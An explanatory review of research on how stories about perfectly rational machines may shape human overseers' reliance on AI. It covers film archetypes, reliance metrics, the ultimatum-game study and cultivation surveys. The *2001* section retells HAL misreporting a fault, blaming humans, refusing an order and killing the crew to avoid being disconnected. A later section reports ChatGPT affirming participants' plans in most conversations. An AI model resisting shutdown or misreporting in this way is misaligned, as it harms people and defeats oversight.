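# How Stories About Machine Intelligence Affect the People Who Oversee AI

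## Stories of the perfectly rational machine, and what calibrated oversight means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person can accept, change or reject an AI system's output before it has consequences. Their employer or society expects this person, the overseer, to catch the system's errors. For example, a doctor reads a scan that software has already marked as clear, a loan officer sees a recommended decision before signing it, and a driver watches the road while the car steers. Oversight works only if overseers have a fair idea of when to go along with the system and when not to.

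Overseers bring ideas about AI to the job, and many of those ideas are older than the system they oversee. Films are one source, and Kurpicz-Briki (2024) notes in *Threat, liberation and relationship* that a search for "artificial intelligence" on IMDb already returned 735 hits in 2020. Fiction, news and marketing repeatedly depict AI as hyper-rational, meaning purely logical, unemotional and seldom or never mistaken. An overseer who believed this would see little point in checking anything. Whether stories have that effect is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because a story can change what someone believes without changing what they do, or change what they do without making their decisions worse.

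### HAL 9000, Commander Data and other machines

HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is probably the best-known case. HAL speaks in an even voice and tells a television interviewer that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake. Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023) says that malevolent robots had until then relied more on brawn than brain, so HAL shocked audiences by calmly refusing an order with the words "I'm sorry, Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that." Sci-fi Interfaces' *Gendered AI* (2019), a series of posts on a website about screen technology, attributes some of the unease HAL causes to its unblinking eye, which gives the viewer no emotional information.

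The plot of *2001* is about oversight. HAL reports that a part of the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts remove the part, test it and find nothing wrong. A twin computer on Earth also contradicts HAL, who blames human error. When the astronauts plan to disconnect HAL, HAL starts killing the crew. The film introduces the claim that HAL is infallible in order to disprove it. HAL also has feelings, and pleads and admits to being afraid as the last astronaut shuts the system down.

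Commander Data, the android officer in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), is the benign version of the perfectly rational machine. Data calculates at great speed, has no emotions for most of the series and would like to be more human. A Time magazine overview of screen AI places Data among the helpers and describes the character as falling short of humanness. Data mostly fails at jokes, idioms and feelings, and the crew seldom has reason to doubt the arithmetic. Someone who learned about machines from Data would expect them to be clumsy with people but dependable with numbers, while someone who learned from HAL might hear the same calm voice and suspect a hidden fault. Stories about perfectly rational machines could therefore make an overseer either more deferential or more suspicious, and it isn't obvious in advance which.

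Most other fictional machines fall into a few familiar roles. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, some of them nonfiction, and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. The servant, such as Rosie in *The Jetsons*, comes from the hope for a life free of work and the fear of becoming redundant. The companion, such as Samantha in *Her* (2013), comes from the hope that AI will fulfil our desires and the fear that people will no longer need each other. The rebel comes from the hope of power over others and the fear of an uprising, and the standard example is Skynet, the defence network in the *Terminator* films. The fourth pair is the hope for much longer lives and the fear of losing one's identity.

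None of these eight labels describes how a machine reasons or how often it is wrong. A servant can be cold or warm, and so can a rebel. HAL begins as a servant and ends as a rebel, speaking in the same level voice throughout. Hyper-rationality is closer to a temperament than to a role, which makes it hard to tell how common it is.

### How common the portrayal is

Content analyses of science fiction mostly count roles and bodies. For *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) collected 565 pages of synopses for 113 films about AI and robots, and used software to group passages by the words they share. The largest group, with 27% of the classified text, featured words about shooting and running, and the researchers named it "antagonist". A "support" group, in which AI fights alongside humans, took 22%, and a "relationship" group, about how humans and their creations live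 together, took 17%. The rest was split among "production" (14%), "rule" (12%) and "institution" (8%). These are shares of text, not of films, and long franchises have a large effect on them. *Star Wars* dominates the support group and *Terminator* the antagonist group. *2001* is in the institution group, with films about governments and supercomputers.

A Japanese team reached a different division. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, asked seven experts from the country's association of science fiction writers to choose AI characters, and then scored 115 of them on traits such as friendliness, consciousness, language ability and human shape. Four clusters came out:

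- human-like characters (46, or 40%)
- "buddies", which work with people but don't look like them (26)
- infrastructure such as Skynet (25)
- simple machines (18)

HAL is a buddy in this scheme. The experts picked characters for variety and discarded near-duplicates, so the percentages can't serve as frequencies for the genre. The team also didn't score emotion, logic or error. The *Gendered AI* data has the same gap. For that dataset, one critic tagged 327 screen characters from 1927 to 2018 for traits such as embodiment, goodness and obedience. Sci-fi Interfaces reports that most of them answer only to their own conscience, while a large proportion serve a master with some room for interpretation. These tags give some idea of the split between rebels and servants, but they don't show how coldly the characters think.

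The closest thing to a count of how often fictional machines act on cold logic comes from robotics. To create test questions about robot ethics for *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall 13,058 moments from 783 works in which a fictional AI or robot made a decision. The model then labelled the bad decisions. Its most common label for how they were made was "lacks empathy", at 18.4%, compared with 12.0% for "deceptive". "Utilitarian calculation", the label closest to cold logic, accounted for only 2.6%.

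There are good reasons not to rely on these figures. The model worked from memory and never processed the films or books. Its list of works includes nonfiction, such as *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book about real algorithms. It also sometimes supplied cold logic where the story has none. It attributed Skynet's nuclear attack to a reasoned wish to preserve life on the planet, but in the film, as Sermanet and colleagues point out, Skynet regards humans as a threat to itself. Such errors inflate the number of interest here. The labels also cover only bad decisions, so they hardly include a character like Data.

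In an informal tally of famous films for the magazine *FilmInk*, Rowena Sample found that evil AIs tend to lack emotion and good ones tend to show it. The only good but unemotional AIs on the list were RoboCop and the robot in *Robot & Frank*. This is only one writer's list, but if the pattern holds more widely, fiction often links unemotional reasoning with danger and is unlikely to encourage people to defer to machines.

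The image of the infallible machine may owe as much to salesmanship as to fiction. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 scholars who work on AI and its future. They described the dominant stories as split between threat and a "silver bullet" that solves intractable problems, and blamed the media, technology companies and science fiction writers. The study gathered expert opinion and did not count stories. Overall, the evidence makes it reasonable to treat the hyper-rational machine as a familiar and recurrent depiction, but not as the main way fiction shows AI.

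### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude that people can report on a questionnaire, while reliance is what they do with an AI's output, such as following it. The two often don't match. Someone may trust a system highly because it keeps agreeing with them, or distrust a system but have to use it anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who made decisions with AI advice and concluded that measures of trust don't show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

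Calibration is the match between how much a person relies on an AI and how reliable it is on the task at hand. If software is excellent on common scans and mediocre on rare ones, a person should rely on it more for the common ones, whatever its average accuracy. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones.

Two further terms name tendencies rather than single mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice more than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than the alternative. It is easy to forget that both definitions depend on how good the advice is. Someone who nearly always follows a nearly perfect system is not showing automation bias, and someone who ignores a bad one is not showing algorithm aversion, so nobody can diagnose either tendency from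 behaviour alone.

Even the count of accepted errors can overstate over-reliance. If a person would have answered wrongly anyway, and sticks with that answer after the AI gives the same one, the usual scoring counts this as over-reliance, although the AI may have changed nothing. For this reason, most experiments now ask for a first answer, show the advice, and then ask for a final answer. Raees and Papangelis found this sequence in 20 of their 22 studies. Researchers can then see who switched when the person was first wrong and the AI right, or the reverse. This sequence makes the experiments less realistic, since a driver or a busy clerk rarely commits to an answer before the machine offers one. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, and seven studies simulated the AI, so most of this evidence concerns people who have never overseen a system for a living.

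### How far advice should move an estimate

Where the answer is a number, the two-step procedure gives a simple measure of reliance. Weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves after seeing the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it. The weight is below 0 if they move away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it. If the first estimate equals the advice, the case is excluded because calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero.

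By itself a weight of 0.75 is neither good nor bad. To judge it, one needs to know how much weight the advice deserved. Suppose that the human's errors and the AI's errors both average out to zero and are independent of each other. Write *h* for the variance of the human's errors (the square of their standard deviation), *a* for the variance of the AI's, and *w* for the weight on the AI. The variance of the combined estimate's error is then

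(1 − *w*)² × *h* + *w*² × *a*

and it is smallest when

*w* = *h* / (*h* + *a*)

The best weight to give the AI's estimate is the variance of the human's errors divided by the sum of both variances. If the human's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and the AI's have a standard deviation of 5, the variances are 100 and 25, so the best weight is 100/125, or 0.8.

The combined estimate then has a standard deviation of about 4.5, compared with 5 for the AI alone and 10 for the human alone. The human's judgment is therefore worth including, even though it is much less accurate than the AI's. The person who moved from 40 to 55 would lose almost no accuracy by giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.8. Weighting the two equally, which may feel fair, gives a standard deviation of about 5.6, which is worse than copying the AI.

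The benchmark's weakest assumption is that the human's errors are independent of the AI's. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both learned from the same flawed records, the human's view adds less. With the standard deviations above and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the best weight on the AI rises to 1, and the human's view adds nothing.

An overseer rarely knows either variance and has to guess, and a story could influence that guess. A machine that never errs has an error variance of zero. Setting *a* = 0 in the formula makes the best weight 1, whatever the human knows, so someone who took the hyper-rational depiction literally would be consistent in copying every output.

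### Two overseers and one hundred outputs

Many overseers accept or reject an AI's output rather than adjust a number. Their performance then depends on two separate things. Discrimination is how well they tell right outputs from wrong ones, and the acceptance threshold is how readily they accept an output, whether it is right or wrong.

Suppose an AI produces 100 outputs, 90 right and 10 wrong. Overseer A accepts 81 of the right outputs and 4 of the wrong ones. Overseer B is more lenient and accepts 87 of the right outputs and 6 of the wrong ones. The last column of the table shows a person who accepts everything without reading it.

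| | Overseer A | Overseer B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 90) | 81 | 87 | 90 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 10) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Right outputs rejected | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Errors in all | 13 | 9 | 10 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.53 | 1.58 | none |
| Cost if accepting a wrong output costs 5 and rejecting a right one costs 1 | 29 | 33 | 50 |

The measure d′ ("d-prime") comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with the problem of spotting faint signals in noise. The theory assumes that each output gives the overseer some impression of how sound it is. Right outputs seem sounder on average, but the impressions left by right and wrong outputs overlap, and each set follows a bell curve of the same width. The overseer accepts any output that seems sounder than the threshold, and d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves,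 in standard deviations.

The measure d′ is the difference between the two acceptance rates after each is converted to its matching point on a standard bell curve. A accepts 90% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, which correspond to 1.28 and −0.25, so d′ is 1.53. B accepts 96.7% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones, which correspond to 1.83 and 0.25, so d′ is 1.58. A and B are therefore about equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and differ almost entirely in how readily they accept an output.

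Which of them is the better overseer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If all errors are equally bad, B does better, with 9 errors to A's 13, and even the person who reads nothing does better than A. That is awkward for anyone who scores oversight by the accuracy of final decisions, the measure that Raees and Papangelis found in 16 of their 22 studies. But accepting a wrong output might be five times as bad as rejecting a right one, if it means a missed tumour and a rejection means a second look. A's total is then 4 × 5 + 9 = 29 and B's is 6 × 5 + 3 = 33, so A does better. The two are equal when accepting a wrong output is exactly three times as bad.

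A belief that machines don't err would most naturally lower the overseer's threshold, turning an A into a B. That would do harm in the clinic but help wherever rejections are expensive. Worse, the belief could also stop the overseer from looking closely. Discrimination would then fall, and changing the threshold could not make up for the loss.

Because the example has only ten wrong outputs, a single decision can change d′ substantially. If A had accepted one more of them, d′ would have dropped from 1.53 to 1.28. A fairly accurate AI makes few errors, so an experiment that uses one needs many trials to show much about who catches them.

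### From story to correct decision

A film or an advertisement affects oversight only if it changes what overseers believe about AI, that belief changes how much they rely on it, and that reliance changes how often they decide correctly. Each of these steps needs its own kind of evidence.

To test whether stories about hyper-rational machines shape beliefs about real AI, researchers need to randomly assign people to see such a depiction or a comparison, then ask them about the logic, emotions and mistakes of real AI systems. Surveying science fiction fans won't settle the question, because people's existing views about machines can affect what they choose to watch. One evening's viewing may also be too little to test cultivation, the theory that repeated exposure to media portrayals gradually shapes beliefs about the real world. That theory concerns years of watching, which researchers can't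 reproduce in a laboratory. Long-term surveys suit it better but provide weaker evidence of cause. It would help to first survey how many people believe that real AI is perfectly rational.

To show that beliefs about an AI affect reliance on it, a study has to change the beliefs while keeping the AI's outputs the same. It then has to measure behaviour, such as how often people accept the AI's advice or how much weight they give it, and not just ask about trust in a questionnaire. Researchers usually change beliefs through framing, which means describing the same system in different words so that any difference in response comes from the description. One possible explanation for such a difference is the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that output is objective and accurate because a machine produced it.

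Testing whether a change in reliance leads to more correct decisions requires known right answers, an AI that is sometimes wrong, and separate counts for its right and wrong outputs. It also requires knowing how much people relied on the AI to begin with, because the same change can help one person and hurt another. In the earlier example, the human's errors had a standard deviation of 10 and the AI's had one of 5. If a story raised everyone's weight of advice by 0.1, an overseer who started at 0.5 would move to 0.6, and their typical error would shrink from 5.6 to 5.0. An overseer who started at 0.9 would move to 1.0, and their typical error would grow from 4.6 to 5.0.

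## Measuring the belief that AI decides by reason

It is easier to find out whether people think of real AI as rational than where they got the idea. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza, 2026), from University College Dublin, provides the most direct measurement of this belief. It reports two surveys and one experiment on how people behave when they think they are facing an AI.

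### A typical AI and a typical person

In the first survey, 100 online participants completed a sentence about how a decision-maker decides, using a scale from 1 ("feeling") to 9 ("reason"). About half of them rated AI and the rest rated a typical person. AI averaged 8.35 and the typical person 4.33, a gap of more than three standard deviations. Most of the gap comes from the ratings of AI, which were close to the end of the scale, while ratings of the typical person were only slightly to the feeling side of the midpoint.

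This kind of scale treats reason and feeling as opposites, although a decision-maker could rely heavily on both. In the second survey, 101 people rated reliance on reason and reliance on feeling separately, for AI and for a typical person. The researchers subtracted the reason rating from the feeling rating to get an index from −8 (all reason) to +8 (all feeling). AI averaged −5.78 and a typical person 1.68, so the result doesn't depend on forcing people to choose between the two.

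Neither survey measured how often participants thought AI was right, although the hyper-rational depiction also presents AI as seldom mistaken. Someone could give AI a 9 for reason and still think it reasons from bad data, just as a viewer of *2001* can find HAL perfectly logical and wrong about the antenna. An overseer who thought this way would have good cause to keep checking the AI's decisions. Vijayakumar and colleagues suggest that fiction and popular culture helped form the belief that AI decides by reason, but they didn't ask participants what they had watched or read.

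### An unfair offer from a machine

The experiment used the ultimatum game, a standard tool in economics. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. Both players get their proposed shares if the responder accepts and nothing if the responder rejects. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. In practice, however, proposers commonly offer 40–50% of the sum, and responders tend to reject offers below 30%, according to *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game*.

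The Dublin researchers told 630 online participants that they would play a single round for $1, either with another person or with a recently developed AI. In fact, every participant was a responder and was offered 10 cents, with 90 cents for the proposer. Among the 626 people in the analysis, 49.2% accepted the offer from the AI (153 of 311) and 37.5% accepted it from the human (118 of 315). The difference is 11.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 19 points.

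Vijayakumar and colleagues interpret the extra acceptances as a sign that people who expect a rational proposer decide more rationally themselves, and so take the 10 cents. To test this, they asked participants after the choice how much the proposer had relied on rational arguments and how much on feeling. They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate variable, in this case the belief about the proposer.

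The analysis first estimates how much the word "AI" shifts the belief. On the same index as before, the AI proposer averaged −1.27 and the human proposer 1.48, a gap of 2.75 points. The analysis then estimates how acceptance varies with the belief among people who faced the same type of proposer. The product of the two estimates is the indirect effect. To gauge its precision, the software draws 5,000 random samples of participants, with replacement, and recalculates the product for each. The middle 95% of these products form the confidence interval, which here excluded zero.

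The odds of acceptance (acceptances divided by rejections) were about 62% higher for the AI's offer than for the human's. The published indirect effect implies that the difference in belief would by itself make the odds about 40% higher (with an interval from 24% to 63%). If the model is right, the belief explains most of the difference in acceptance between the AI and the human proposer.

### Other explanations for the acceptances

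The model may be wrong, because the researchers randomised only the proposer, not the belief. Someone who accepts 10 cents from a machine may decide afterwards that the offer was reasonable, which would produce much the same data. Vijayakumar and colleagues acknowledge this and propose measuring the belief some days before the game.

The game may also have changed people's answers. The AI's average was −5.78 in the second survey but only −1.27 here, while the human averages were similar (1.68 and 1.48). The comparison is rough because the questions were worded differently, but people seem to have been much less sure that AI decides by reason when asked about a particular AI that had just made them a stingy offer than when asked about AI in general.

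Accepting the offer does not have to reflect rationality either. Many people reject a low offer to punish the person who made it, and there is little point in punishing a machine. People may also expect less fairness from machines and so take less offence. However, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) found stricter standards for machines. The study paid 2,658 British and American participants for correctly guessing how most others would rate the social appropriateness of various decisions. Participants rated it as more appropriate to reject an offer from a language model than the same offer from a human.

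In that study the language model acted for a person who had delegated the decision, which may matter a great deal. The Dublin paper doesn't mention who would receive the AI's 90 cents. *Social preferences toward humans and machines* (von Schenk and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 1,198 people, found that cooperation with machines depends on what people know about the machine's earnings. Without that information, participants showed little concern for the machine's payoff and formed convenient beliefs about where the money went. *Ultimatum Bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues) likewise found that people were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human.

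Ozkes and colleagues also varied the type of algorithm, which comes closer to testing the Dublin explanation. One algorithm imitated human behaviour and another maximised its gains. If people match the rationality of their opponent, participants should have treated the two differently, but they generally did not. They also generally treated algorithms no differently from humans.

Other ultimatum experiments don't show a consistent preference for the machine's offer either. *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* reports that when the game included a third, passive player, responders accepted 53% of a computer's offers and 52% of human offers. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran several economic games with 3,552 participants for *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* and found less fairness, trust and cooperation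 when ChatGPT took over the partner's decisions. According to Niszczota and Antoniou, responders in that study demanded more from the language model before accepting. The Dublin difference may be real for the game as the researchers set it up, but it doesn't hold for bargaining with machines in general.

A game in which the best choice depends on how opponents reason gives better evidence that people adjust to a supposedly rational machine. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played in groups of three, each choosing a whole number from 0 to 100. The number closest to two-thirds of the group's average won. A player who expects random choices should aim near 33. A player who expects the others to have worked that out should go lower, and if everyone continues this reasoning indefinitely, they all choose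 0.

The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Those who chose 0 cited the models' ability to reason and, unexpectedly, their willingness to cooperate. They were wrong about these early models (GPT-3.5 and Claude 2), which both chose 50. Choosing 0 would still have won, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50.

In both games the AI is an opponent, whereas an overseer deals with an AI that offers information. Ten cents is worth the same whoever offers it, so a responder learns nothing useful from the proposer's rationality. An overseer looking at a scan doesn't know the right answer, so believing that the AI reasons well is a reason to give its output more weight. The matching that Vijayakumar and colleagues propose could even help oversight, if people who expect a rational machine think harder themselves. Their experiment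 can't settle this because accepting 10 cents requires no checking.

### The machine heuristic

The machine heuristic is the assumption that a machine's output is objective and accurate. It is closer to what an overseer needs to judge than a belief about how the machine decides. S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher, introduced the idea in 2008 with computer-selected news in mind.

Molina and Sundar (2024), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, distinguish two versions of this shortcut: a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, and a negative one, the belief that machines can't make nuanced subjective judgments. They studied content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a website should remove, and found that people who distrust other humans tend to be more positive about machines. Fear of AI, political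 ideology and heavy use of technology also helped predict which version a person would apply.

The Dublin ratings are compatible with both versions. Someone who thinks AI decides by reason alone might trust it to spot a banned phrase but not to recognise sarcasm. A high score for reason therefore doesn't show whether the person will tend to accept or reject an AI's output.

Researchers long inferred the machine heuristic from its supposed effects, such as higher ratings for news from a machine. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, built a questionnaire to measure it directly. They drew up candidate statements from a definition of the concept and from the open-ended answers of 270 people. They then gave the statements to 448 others and used exploratory factor analysis to find groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. Finally, they used confirmatory factor analysis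 to check whether the same grouping fitted the answers of another 411 people.

The finished scale has seven items, which reflect how strongly a person holds the belief. Yang and Sundar also identified six sets of labels for machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. They treat these as ingredients of the belief, which, unlike symptoms, need not rise and fall together. A person can therefore regard machines as fair without regarding them as expert. None of the six sets is named "rational" or "unemotional", which is another reason to distinguish the Dublin measure from the machine heuristic. The German surveys in *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* use a shorter measure, with a direct question about whether AI is "error-free". The Dublin surveys omit this part of the hyper-rational depiction.

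Some people do state the heuristic in their own words. *When the source is a bot* describes interviews in which a dozen users of Microsoft's Bing-Chat gave this kind of reason for trusting it. One asked, "What do I know compared to it?" Another had never thought to open the sources the chatbot gave. Such behaviour would be worrying in an overseer, though the evidence comes from a few people explaining themselves afterwards.

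Larger samples show weaker belief that AI is objective. Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, had 820 Americans read a news article about the weather or the stock market in July 2023. The byline named either a human reporter or an "algorithm reporter". Participants then rated their agreement that a story by an algorithm must be objective and free of bias, averaging 2.89 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The algorithm byline didn't significantly raise their agreement.

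Readers in Waddell's experiment found the article slightly more credible when the byline was human (5.24 against 5.04 out of 7). The difference appeared only among readers whom the instructions had told about the author. Only about half of the others could later say who had written the article. A label can't trigger a shortcut in people who don't notice it, so weak byline effects partly reflect inattention. But nearly everyone who had been told about the author remembered who it was, and they still didn't favour the algorithm.

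People who endorse the heuristic give higher ratings, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the questionnaire may partly measure a tendency to believe what one reads. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people an accurate or inaccurate tweet from a human or an AI profile. People who endorsed the heuristic more strongly gave higher ratings of credibility and accuracy, but the type of profile made no difference in the full sample. A difference appeared only in a later analysis of people who endorsed the heuristic strongly.

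An experiment on conspiracy theories shows how misleading such correlations can be. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue with people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a human, but used the same chatbot and instructions for both. Among people who knew it was an AI, those who endorsed the machine heuristic more strongly changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.33). Taken alone, this correlation could suggest that the AI persuaded people because they thought machines were objective.

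The randomised comparison points the other way. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 percentage points among people who thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a human. Participants also rated the supposed AI as less neutral. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which makes the two groups less comparable, although the difference between them survived several checks. As in the Dublin game, Ballot and colleagues measured the belief afterwards, so people may have thought better of machines because the conversation had persuaded them.

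### Rational advisers and unchanged donations

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined perceived rationality and advice together. They entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. Before deciding, some discussed it in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no advice. The lottery was real, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision.

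Participants rated the AI advisers as much more rational than the human ones (5.82 against 4.45 on a seven-point scale), and as more trustworthy and convincing. But average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed that the adviser was human, which makes the comparison less clear, but the pattern held when the researchers analysed only those who believed it.

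Participants may have based their high ratings on the conversation they had rather than on any prior belief about machines. ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for human advisers, and it more often gave facts and reasons.

Another, more ordinary explanation for the unchanged donations is that when advisers suggested a figure, the AI and the humans suggested nearly the same one, £36.70 and £35.90. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for its own decision outside a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, so its advice had moved a long way toward what participants were inclined to do. It affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

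When advice is this close to what people already plan to give, even a large difference in how much they rely on it would hardly show. Suppose two people each plan to give £30 and hear a suggestion of £36. If one gives the advice a weight of 0.8 and the other a weight of 0.4, they will give £34.80 and £32.40. The group averages were uncertain by about £4 in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of £2.40. Its result is therefore weak evidence that people ignored an adviser they considered rational.

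The two experiments suggest that ratings of rationality are a poor guide to behaviour. In the Dublin game, the AI and the human differed by about 0.6 standard deviations in perceived rationality, and acceptance differed by 12 percentage points. In the donation experiment, perceived rationality differed more, by about 1.0 standard deviation, but behaviour barely differed. The tasks were very different, which probably matters more than the ratings. How much to give to charity has no correct answer that a more rational adviser would be more likely to know, and an adviser who agrees with the plan gives people little reason to change it. A belief in AI's rationality can affect decisions much more when there is a right answer and the AI's output contradicts the overseer's own judgment.

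## Films, television and fictional robots

The Dublin surveys did not settle whether fiction helps form the belief that AI decides by reason. Other researchers have asked people about films and television, mostly in surveys and mostly about robots. Their results conflict even on whether people who watch more science fiction think better or worse of machines, and they show very little about what viewers do when a real AI gives them an answer.

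### Cultivation theory

Much of this research draws on cultivation theory, the idea that media portrayals gradually shape beliefs. George Gerbner introduced the theory in the 1960s during a project on the influence of television. His best-known example was violence. According to Simply Psychology's *Cultivation Theory In Media*, he coined the term "mean world syndrome" for the tendency of people who watch violent television to see the world as more dangerous than it is.

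To test cultivation theory, researchers ask people about the real world and check whether heavy viewers give more answers that resemble television's version of it. According to EBSCO's *Cultivation theory*, they also consider people's other sources of information and their age, sex, income and education.

The questions measure two kinds of cultivation. First-order cultivation concerns estimates of fact, such as the share of people who become victims of crime each year, while second-order cultivation concerns attitudes, such as whether most people deserve trust. In an overseer, a first-order effect might be a wrong estimate of how often AI makes mistakes, and a second-order effect might be a general respect for or dread of machines.

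In *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) relate people's exposure to news and entertainment to their views of how AI will develop. Artificial general intelligence is a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Someone could have firm views about the future of AI without any idea of how often a particular system is wrong.

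Gerbner's cultivation theory suits a medium that repeats much the same message. Portrayals of AI vary more, so researchers often use a narrower version, genre-specific cultivation, which looks at one kind of programme at a time. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work suggesting that how much people watch of a genre can affect their attitudes more strongly than how much television they watch overall.

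Even a genre may be too broad a category. If HAL and Commander Data influence viewers in opposite directions, their effects could cancel out, and hours spent on science fiction would predict nothing. The surveys record films, robots or viewing frequency, but not exposure to perfectly rational machines.

### Viewers of robot films

In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) surveyed 287 people, 132 at a London film event and 155 online. They asked which of 12 robot films each person had seen and measured negative attitudes toward robots with an 11-item scale. People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes. The correlation was −0.28, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitude.

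The researchers had classed half the films as positive portrayals and half as negative. Three of the positive films, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, were each weakly linked to better attitudes. *2001*, classed as negative, had no detectable link to attitudes in either direction.

The results for individual films are weak. Riek and colleagues describe them as corrected for the number of tests, but the published statistics correspond to uncorrected p-values of about 0.03 to 0.05. With 12 films, the usual correction would require a p-value below about 0.004.

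The larger problem is self-selection. People who like technology probably watch more films about it, as Riek and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose enthusiasm for technology correlates at 0.53 with the number of robot films a person has seen and at −0.53 with negative attitudes toward robots. Multiplying the two gives −0.28, so enthusiasm alone could produce the whole result. Those would be fairly strong correlations, but weaker ones would still account for part of the result.

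An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who watches what. Enthusiasts are then about equally likely to be in either group, so a later difference between the groups that is too large to be explained by chance must come from the films. In a survey, researchers can adjust for enthusiasm only if they measured it well.

Older viewers gave answers similar to those in the Riek survey. For *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (2016), Sundar, Waddell and Jung asked 379 people with an average age of 66 to recall robots they had seen in the media. Those who recalled more robots were less anxious about robots, and those who recalled human-like or sympathetic ones had more positive attitudes. The survey also covered how useful and easy to use people thought robots would be, and whether they intended to adopt one. Recall is an imperfect measure of viewing, because someone fond of robots may remember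 more of them after the same amount of viewing.

By contrast, a 2015 national survey of 1,541 Americans by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee found that people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. Pintér (2026) describes the survey in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of English-language research on AI and robots in science fiction.

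Sundar and colleagues also asked about anxiety, so a difference between liking robots and fearing them can't fully explain the disagreement. Liang and Lee used a random sample of the public, so their results describe Americans in general better. Their study is no better at separating cause from effect, since people who already worry about machines may enjoy stories in which those worries come true.

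The kind of story may matter as well. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans that Pintér also describes, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that science fiction viewers were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Opposition was more common among viewers of frightening series such as *Terminator* than among viewers of hopeful series such as *Star Trek*. The series may have shaped their viewers' attitudes, as genre-specific cultivation would predict, but it is also possible that optimists prefer *Star Trek*. These surveys measured attitudes and intentions, not reliance.

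### Changes over six months

A panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, gives somewhat better evidence of cause. Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. Both times, they asked whether people supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI, and combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

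The researchers then compared people who had given similar answers in March. Among them, those who watched more science fiction became, on average, neither more nor less supportive by autumn. The estimated difference between people who watched it nearly every day and people who rarely did was 0.06 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points either way. The corresponding difference for technology news was 0.30 points, in favour of AI. Cultivation theory would predict this direction, because AI coverage at the time presented the technology as progress more often than as a danger beyond control (55% against 33%).

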